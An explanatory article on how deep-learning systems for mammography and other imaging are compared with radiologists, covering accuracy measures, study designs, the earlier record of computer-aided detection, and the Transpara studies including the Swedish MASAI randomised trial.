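# AI against radiologists: the imaging studies of 2019 and 2020 and what carried over to clinical practice

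## How an AI system is compared with radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans, which show the body in cross-section. In 2019 and 2020, a series of papers reported that computer systems could interpret some of these images at least as accurately as radiologists. The images were mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, and CT scans of the chest and head. The systems used deep learning, in which software learns to perform a task from a large number of examples.

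Whether such a result holds up in a hospital depends a good deal on which images and radiologists the researchers chose and what they counted as the right answer. Many of the methods for these comparisons come from breast screening, where researchers were studying radiologists with and without computer help well before deep learning.

### The radiologist's decision and the system's score

Breast screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms. The radiologist examines two views of each breast, normally next to the woman's earlier mammograms, and decides whether to return her to routine screening or call her back for further tests (a recall). American radiologists record their judgement on the BI-RADS scale, where 0 means that more imaging is needed, 1 is negative and 5 is highly suspicious for cancer. Researchers then divide the scores into positive and negative. In *Diagnostic Accuracy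 of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) counted scores of 0, 4 and 5 as positive, and a 3 as well if the radiologist asked for immediate follow-up.

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram. Disagreements, or at some centres all recalls, go to a further reading called arbitration.

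Cancer is rare among screened women. North American programmes find three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of how people search medical images. An English trial found 8.0 per 1,000, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. In the American data of Lehman and colleagues, radiologists recalled about 9 women in 100 and found about 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations (the cancer detection rate), so they recalled about twenty women for each cancer they found.

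A deep-learning classifier turns the same image into a score, commonly between 0 and 1. It takes in the image as a grid of brightness values and passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic. In the usual design, small filters slide across the image and compute weighted sums of neighbouring values. Early layers respond to edges and spots, later layers respond to larger patterns made up of those edges and spots, and the last layer produces the score. The program learns the weights during training, from thousands of images whose outcome the developers already know. It computes a score for each image, measures how far the score is from the right answer (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the scores stop improving.

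The score ranks images by suspicion, but a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of cancer. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as a positive finding. Good practice is to set it using a separate set of images before using the test images, because picking the threshold that works best on the test images overstates the system's performance.

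A fixed threshold can still perform worse at another hospital. Scanners, image processing and patients vary between hospitals, and a difference between the images used to tune a system and those it is later used on (distribution shift) can raise or lower all the scores. A threshold that clears 90% of healthy people at one hospital may clear fewer at the next, even if the system still ranks the images well. Researchers therefore give more weight to external validation, a test on patients from places or times not used to build the system.

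### Measures of accuracy

Every measure starts from a reference standard, which is what the researchers accept as the truth about each case, such as a biopsy result or several years without a cancer diagnosis. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the radiologist or AI system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom they clear.

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on how common the disease is, so researchers can estimate both on an enriched test set, which has far more disease, or more difficult cases, than the clinic sees. But the share of alarms that turn out to be cancer depends heavily on how common the disease is. For a system with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that share would be much higher on a test set enriched with cancers than in a screening programme with the English cancer rate.

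| | Enriched test set | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People with cancer | 200 | 80 |
| Cancers flagged | 170 | 68 |
| Cancers missed | 30 | 12 |
| People without cancer | 800 | 9,920 |
| False alarms | 80 | 992 |
| Share of alarms that are cancer | 68% | 6.4% |

The system is equally accurate in both columns. The share of alarms that are cancer, the positive predictive value, equals (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)), where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. When prevalence is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so most alarms are false. The system in the table would recall 10.6% of the women, about three times the 3.4% that two human readers recalled in the English trial. A specificity of 90% can look respectable in a paper and still be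 unusable in that programme, where double reading reached 97.4%.

Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Lowering the threshold score for flagging a case catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

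For example, suppose three cancers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four healthy images score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The cancer at 0.9 scores higher than all four healthy images, the one at 0.6 higher than three and the one at 0.3 higher than two. The cancer therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75. The AUC is the same whichever threshold is used, but the system's errors change. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three cancers and clears three of the four healthy images. At 0.25, it catches all three cancers but clears only two healthy images.

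That independence from the threshold is convenient, but it is also the measure's main weakness, because a clinic works at one point on the curve. Much of the area may come from thresholds at which half of healthy people would be recalled, which no programme would tolerate. Lehman and colleagues therefore computed only the part of the area within the range of false-alarm rates seen among their radiologists. Another common solution is to set the AI's threshold so that its specificity equals the radiologists' and then compare sensitivities.

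A radiologist's recall decisions give only one point on the plot, so researchers also ask readers to rate their suspicion, often from 0 to 100, to get a curve. Ratings and decisions can lead to different results. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), readers gave both for every case. With AI help their AUC rose modestly, but the accuracy of their decisions did not change significantly.

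### How the reference standard can favour the human readers

A positive case is usually easy to confirm, because a pathologist examines the tissue, but confirming a negative one takes time. A woman who gets the all-clear may have a missed cancer that is found only when she develops symptoms before her next screen is due (an interval cancer) or at a later screen. Researchers therefore have to decide how long to wait before they call a mammogram negative. Lehman and colleagues waited 12 months, or until the next screen if that came sooner.

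When a study compares an AI with the radiologists who made the original decisions, a short follow-up period favours the radiologists. Their recalls lead to biopsies, so the cancers they spotted are recorded at once. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologist cleared, nobody performs a biopsy because of that flag, so a real cancer counts as a false alarm unless it is diagnosed before follow-up ends.

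Suppose that radiologists recall 60 women who have cancer and that the AI flags 50 of them. Over the next 12 months, 10 more women are diagnosed with cancer, 6 of whom the AI had flagged. The radiologists have then detected 60 of 70 cancers (86%) and the AI 56 (80%). Over the following two years, another 10 women are diagnosed, and the AI had again flagged 6. The radiologists have now detected 60 of 80 cancers (75%) and the AI 62 (78%). The longer follow-up has reversed the ranking, although the images and scores are the same.

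A longer follow-up includes some cancers that did not yet exist on the day of the mammogram, which no reader could have found. Even so, a follow-up that runs past the next screen, as in Google's 2020 mammography paper, is fairer to the AI than one of 12 months.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

In the cheapest design, researchers run the AI on archived images and compare its output with the recall decisions that radiologists made in the clinic. These studies can include tens of thousands of people at the natural rate of disease. The radiologists had the patient's earlier images and history, and they knew their decisions would affect the patient. The design measures the AI's stand-alone performance, which is the accuracy of its output with no human involved. It cannot show what would have happened if radiologists had received that output. The follow-up problem also affects this design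 most, because the radiologists' own choices partly determine which cancers the record contains.

In a reader study, also called a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists read the same images under controlled conditions, and the researchers compare them with one another and with the AI. Such a study can show how much radiologists differ, and it can test them and the software on identical cases. None of these readers decided who had a biopsy, but whoever originally read the images did, so some of that bias can remain. Collecting 200 cancers at the English rate takes about 25,000 mammograms, which is too many to ask a dozen radiologists to read, so the set is nearly always enriched with extra cancers. The radiologists are then working in conditions unlike those in their own clinic.

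Assisted reading comes closer to how hospitals use most of these products. Researchers compare how a radiologist reads images with and without the AI's output. Ideally every reader reads every case both ways, in random order. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes how researchers often leave at least a month between sessions so that readers don't remember the cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a gap of six weeks. A stand-alone result cannot replace this experiment, because even an accurate AI adds nothing if radiologists ignore its correct results, and it does harm if they follow its errors.

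The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires makers of software that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to show that readers perform better with the software than without it, under its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The guidance allows makers to do this in a laboratory. It also lists details that can change the result, including whether the marks appear during the first look or only after it, how many there are, and their size and shape.

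None of the three designs shows what happens to patients. Finding that out requires a prospective study, ideally a randomised trial in which chance decides whose images go through the AI. The FDA acknowledges that a field test may be impractical when the disease is rare, because it would need an enormous number of patients. Systematic reviews have since found few prospective tests among the early deep-learning studies.

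### Why radiologists read differently in the laboratory

The FDA's guidance warns that the clinic is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and there is direct evidence for this from mammography. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) gave nine experienced radiologists mammograms they had read in the clinic, along with others that none of them had seen. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. If this result is typical, an AI that beats a panel of radiologists in a laboratory has beaten them when they were performing worse than they do at work.

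Radiologists may not perform the same on a test set as they do in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tested this in Australia with ten expert readers, each of whom reread 200 of their own past cases. Agreement between the clinical reports and the rereadings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.72 when the readers had the earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they did not. This is close to the 0.77 that a second group reached when rereading the same images under identical conditions, so a good part of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. The readers tended to do better on the test sets than in the clinic, probably because their sensitivity rose.

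Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier work found the opposite because, in some of those studies, the clinical readers had extra help, such as ultrasound images, that the laboratory readers lacked. A weakness of their own design is that they aimed to give each reader a set with ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the same reader had missed. An even split fixes clinical sensitivity on the set at around 50%, well below what an expert normally achieves, so one would expect it to rise on a second reading in any setting. For half of the readers, they could not find enough missed cancers to reach ten.

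Some of the laboratory effect comes from enrichment itself, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped test cases into the ordinary workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing. They missed more of the cancers than colleagues from the same practice did in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

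An enriched set can make the human readers look more sensitive than they are on a normal working day, and it may also make them call more healthy images suspicious. The software's threshold does not change, because the software does not form expectations about how common disease is. Enrichment can still change the AI's results if the researchers fill the set with unusually hard or obvious cases.

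Radiologists in a laboratory study don't have to tell a healthy woman that she needs a biopsy, or answer for a missed tumour. This probably also affects how they read scans, though it is not obvious in which direction. The lack of earlier scans is a clearer handicap. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025) reports that most studies find previous mammograms raise radiologists' specificity and cut false positives without changing sensitivity. A radiologist who can see that a dense patch has looked the same for six years leaves it alone. Many reader studies remove the old images because the AI cannot use them. This makes the comparison even-handed, but the radiologists' scores no longer reflect their performance in clinical practice.

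### Allowing for both readers and cases

A study with 10 readers and 500 cases yields 5,000 readings that are not independent. Many readers tend to miss the same subtle cancer, and a cautious reader is cautious on every case. For the results to apply to radiologists and patients in general, the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations.

The uncertainty in the average result can be roughly divided into three parts. One shrinks with more cases, another only with more readers, and the third with more of either. If the benefit from AI help varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.04 in AUC, this variation alone gives a standard error of 0.04 ÷ √5, or 0.018, with 5 readers, even if each of them reads a million images. With 20 readers it is 0.009. An analysis that leaves out the variation between readers can produce a very small p-value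 even though its result describes only the few radiologists who took part.

Two standard methods are used to analyze studies in which several readers interpret the same cases. The method of Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz recomputes each reader's AUC with one case left out at a time, to measure how much each case affects the result, and then runs an analysis of variance over readers and cases together. Obuchowski and Rockette's method starts from one AUC per reader and condition and accounts for the correlation between the errors of readers who read the same images. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that uses these methods to calculate how many readers and cases a planned study needs.

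Researchers usually compare a stand-alone AI with the average performance of a panel of radiologists. An AI can exceed that average and still perform worse than several members of the panel.

### Non-inferiority and superiority

Researchers often want to show that an AI is about as accurate as radiologists, because such a system could still save work. The proper tool is a non-inferiority test, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Before the study, the researchers fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy they will treat as unimportant. Afterwards, they compute a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy and check whether its unfavourable end stays inside the margin.

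A study might set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points of sensitivity. Suppose that in a test on 400 cancers, the AI alone finds 20 and the radiologists alone find 24, with agreement on the rest. The AI's sensitivity is then 1 point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.2 points lower to 2.2 points higher. The whole interval lies above −5, so the AI is non-inferior. The test does not show that it is superior, because the interval includes zero.

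If the study had only 100 cancers, with 5 that only the AI finds and 6 that only the radiologists find, the AI's sensitivity would still be 1 point lower. But the confidence interval would run from 7.5 points lower to 5.5 points higher, so the study would be inconclusive. To show superiority, the whole interval must lie above zero. If the AI alone finds 36 of 400 cancers and the radiologists alone find 16, the AI's sensitivity is 5 points higher, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.5, which shows superiority.

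The non-inferiority margin is a medical judgement. A margin of five percentage points in sensitivity corresponds to 4 more missed cancers among the 80 in the screening example. A non-inferiority result also applies only to the measure tested, so a system can be non-inferior on sensitivity and still send many more healthy women for further tests.

### The precedent of computer-aided detection

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of pattern-recognition software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Radiologists were meant to read the image first, then look at the marks and decide which deserved attention.

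Early studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses, assuming the radiologists acted on the right marks. Freer and Ulissey then tried CAD on 12,860 patients at a community breast centre, recording each reading before and after the marks appeared. With CAD, the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5% and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks.

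*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reported a laboratory test with 19 radiologists, using a deliberately difficult set of mammograms that other readers had originally passed as negative. CAD raised the share of cancers that the radiologists identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised false recalls from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more people. Some of the gain may therefore have come from readers becoming more willing to recall people, which they could have done without software.

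Results from ordinary practice were worse. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), with CAD in use the facilities recalled 32% more women and performed 20% more biopsies, with no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. The study provided little evidence about sensitivity because the facilities had chosen whether to adopt CAD and only 156 cancers fell in the CAD period. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, which NEJM Clinician summarised, found much less harm. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

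The best result for CAD came from a randomised trial in England. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or, for the great majority, to both. The single reader with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers, and the two readers detected 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD against 3.4% with double reading, a small but significant difference. CAD therefore performed about as well as a second reader. American clinics mostly had no second reader to replace, so the relevant comparison for them was one radiologist with CAD against one without.

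Lehman and colleagues compared newer, digital mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software, in case they were still learning to use it, made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). The study was observational, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about that subgroup, but the data show no sign of the 20% gain that CAD's supporters had hoped for.

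Part of their explanation is that even if CAD found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, the radiologist would have to pick out that one correct mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Early studies had measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms, but the "high sensitivity" they reported did not lead to more cancers being found in the clinic.

By then CAD had long been routine. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year. In 2016, over 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022).

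## Transpara: from 101 radiologists to a randomised trial

Transpara is a deep-learning program for mammograms, made by ScreenPoint Medical in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. In 2019, researchers reported that it was about as accurate as the average of 101 radiologists. Two years later, a newer version was used in the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, which enrolled more than 100,000 Swedish women.

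### The comparison with 101 radiologists

In *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz, Ioannis Sechopoulos and colleagues reused nine data sets from earlier reader studies in the United States and six European countries. Radiologists had already scored every case, so the team only had to run Transpara (version 1.4.0) on the same images. The sets contained 2,652 examinations, 653 from women with cancer, and 28,296 readings, about eleven per examination. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, 53 of the readers were American, split equally between breast specialists and general radiologists, and the other 48 were European breast specialists.

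Transpara's AUC was 0.840, against an average of 0.814 for the radiologists, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.055). This met the non-inferiority margin of 0.05, but the interval includes zero, so the study did not show that the AI was better. Transpara had a higher AUC than 62 of the 101 radiologists, but in every data set it did worse than the most accurate radiologist, as The ASCO Post's *Artificial Intelligence vs Radiologists in Breast Cancer Detection With Digital Mammography* pointed out.

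The result was reported under headlines such as Medical Xpress' *Study finds robots can detect breast cancer as well as radiologists* (2019). In the same article, Sechopoulos described the team's more modest aim of learning how good these systems could be before deciding how to bring them into screening.

The 2019 study found that Transpara ranked mammograms about as well as an average radiologist working alone, which is a narrower claim than the headline. A quarter of the examinations in its test sets came from women with cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in the Swedish programme that later tried the software. Radiologists may also read differently in a laboratory than in practice. The study did not compare Transpara with the double reading that European programmes use.

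Later evidence also suggests that AI's lead over radiologists depends on the type of study. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review in which AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of digital mammography, against 0.81 for the human readers. When researchers compared AI with the original decisions on consecutive screening examinations, the two performed about equally. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from radiologists reading below their usual standard in reader studies. But comparisons with original decisions tend to favour the radiologists, so the second result may understate AI's relative performance.

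Some of the 2019 paper's authors had ties to ScreenPoint and to a manufacturer of mammography equipment. The Swedish trial had public and charitable funding, but its principal investigator, Kristina Lång, had served on an advisory board for the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers.

Researchers also tested Transpara as an aid to radiologists. In a reader study that *ESR Essentials* describes, AI help raised the readers' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading time hardly changed (146 seconds per case without the AI and 149 with it). The gains were modest and did not show whether the software could take over any of the radiologists' work.

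### How the trial used the software

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), compared ordinary double reading with a procedure in which Transpara's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for routine screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. Of these, 172 opted out, and the trial randomised the other 105,934.

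Dropping a reader risks missing cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), who reported the first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. They judged the risk acceptable because cancers are concentrated at the top of Transpara's scale. In earlier tests of the same version (1.7.0) on archived mammograms, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers and 45% of interval cancers received the highest score.

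Once the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each examination to the double-reading group or the AI group. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session a radiologist rolled a die and read mammograms from the double-reading group on a 1, 2 or 3, and from the AI group on a 4, 5 or 6.

In the AI group, Transpara scored every examination from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The second reader could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.

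The radiologist saw the score from the start, in the worklist and on the image monitor. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks and turned them on at the end. Transpara never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, but it labelled roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

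Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score before the reading. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and the team wanted to use this tendency. A radiologist who sees a low score should be slower to call a harmless shadow suspicious, and one who sees a high score should look harder. The risk is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.

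In the results from the trial's first 80,000 women, the cancer detection rate rose sharply with the score. Radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one in about 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The extra-high-risk group made up 1.2% of the examinations but contained 56% of the cancers found in the AI group. The low rate at scores of 1 to 7 could partly reflect missed cancers, because a single radiologist who knew the score was low read each of those mammograms. Researchers had to wait for data on interval cancers to check this.

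The same data show how much the result depended on the radiologists. Of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, the radiologists recalled 416, and 208 of these had cancer. Automatically recalling everyone with that score would have meant recalling 7.2% of all the women, about three times as many as the radiologists recalled in total. It would also have missed the 36 cancers the radiologists found among women with lower scores. Even among women with extra-high-risk examinations, the radiologists recalled only 39%, which suggests that they did not simply follow the AI.

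### More cancers with fewer readings

The first analysis checked safety, and the researchers could have halted the trial if single reading had cut the detection rate to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 in the double-reading group (5.1 per 1,000). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the analysis showed that detection had not fallen but did not establish that it had risen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

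The second analysis covered the whole trial. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls were 8% higher, which was not a significant difference, and false positives hardly differed. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines results from the two papers, with the interval cancer counts taken from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

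| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
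| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 44% saving in readings follows almost directly from the design, because only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had a score of 10 and therefore a second reader. Including consensus meetings, radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the other. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, they estimated that the saving in the first 80,000 women was 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

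The 29% increase in detection is harder to explain, because the AI group differed from the other group in several ways. Its radiologists saw a score and marks on the images, and mostly worked alone. The trial had no group in which one radiologist read each woman's images without AI, and none in which two radiologists used AI for every woman, so its results cannot separate the effects of the score, the marks and the number of readers.

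Comparisons with other screening procedures suggest that results depend on how AI is used. Hernström and colleagues cite Spanish screening in which two radiologists read with AI support. Among women aged 50 to 69, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, a gain similar to the Swedish one at that age, but the radiologists did no fewer readings and recalled 6.6% of women. In Sweden and Hungary, other procedures in which AI supplemented a single reader raised detection by only 4–5%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that differences in software or workflow may explain the smaller gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates a pooled gain for MASAI and two other prospective trials but advises readers not to use it, because the trials addressed different questions.

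The gain may also have grown as the trial went on, since it was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the second. Subtracting the first totals from the second gives 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other among the roughly 26,000 women added later. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software, or came to trust it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. None of the radiologists except Lång knew the early results while the trial was still enrolling. The numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part.

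### What the interval cancers showed

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed and tend to be aggressive. Lång calls their rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. The researchers decided in advance to count the AI procedure as non-inferior if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and enrolled 100,000 women to be able to test this.

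The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

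Some accounts of the trial went further. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) said Transpara had contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*. A few days earlier, Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) had quoted the researchers' acknowledgement that the trial was too small to show superiority. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

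The AI group also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable features. It had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 against 48 that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise at an advanced tumour stage, and 43 against 59 of the subtypes that generally have a worse outlook than luminal A, the most common one. Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively. The three categories overlap heavily, since many large cancers are also of the aggressive subtypes, and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

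Sensitivity did improve significantly (p = 0.031), and the improvement held across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are the hardest to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without, according to Hall. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Most of the gain came from the extra cancers found at screening, since the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4% if it had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did.

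### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Because the women were randomly assigned, about the same number in each group should have had a cancer at screening or developed one in the next two years. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Apart from chance, there are two possible explanations for the 65 extra cancers. Some were probably cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening, when they were larger. Others may have been cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they do not need.

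The early results gave some reason to worry, because 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the safety analysis were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. Lång and colleagues noted that after older computer-aided detection was introduced, Fenton's team saw 34% more in situ cancers and no rise in invasive ones. Lång's team suspected that AI, like the older software, might be oversensitive to calcium deposits, a typical sign of in situ disease.

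The full trial made overdiagnosis less of a concern. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Each group had three low-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the in situ type most likely to stay harmless, but there were 32 high-grade ones with AI and 20 without it. The radiologists also detected 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without it. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the pattern as a real clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

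Other figures from the same analysis are less clearly favourable. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind, while grade III tumours rose only from 29 to 35. The AI group also had more intermediate-grade cancers of the milk ducts (29 against 20), which Hernström and colleagues acknowledge could add to overdiagnosis. Screening with AI detected fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which are often subtle on a mammogram, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

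The measures researchers most often report cannot show whether AI finds cancers earlier or finds more harmless ones. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* presents AI as a way to reduce over-detection and cites the trial's detection rate, false positives, share of recalls that were cancer, and workload. But detecting a harmless cancer improves several of these figures, as well as sensitivity, if a biopsy confirms it. Later screening rounds would give better evidence. If the AI procedure mostly found cancers earlier, the women in the double-reading group should have more cancers, and larger ones, at their next screen. If the gap in total cancers never closes, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation. Gommers and colleagues followed the women for two years after one round, so their analysis cannot distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

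### How far the result extends

The trial tested whether a screening programme could safely reorganise its work around the software, which the 2019 comparison had not examined. The procedure needed an accurate ranking, because it would have failed if many cancers had received low scores. But the benefit also depended on radiologists dismissing most of the AI's alarms, and no radiologist in the earlier study responded to Transpara's output.

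The trial also took place under quite particular conditions, with all the reading done at one unit in Malmö on images from one model of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Less experienced radiologists might recall more healthy women when nobody checks their readings. Swedish radiologists also recall very few women, about 2 in 100 compared with roughly 9 in 100 in the American data on computer-aided detection. The trial gives little evidence of what the software would do in countries that already use one reader, because they have no second reading to save.

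The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women in the target population had an immigrant background, so no one can check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the trial's size and design but noted that it had not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. Measuring any effect on breast cancer deaths would take many more years.

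Swedish health authorities have not waited for those answers. Lång said in Lund University's announcement of the final result that many regions had already begun to use AI-supported screening, and that getting started mostly meant connecting the software to existing computer systems. In the 2023 paper, Lång and colleagues had warned that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time. Radiologists who now use the procedure routinely have evidence of its safety that those in the trial did not have.

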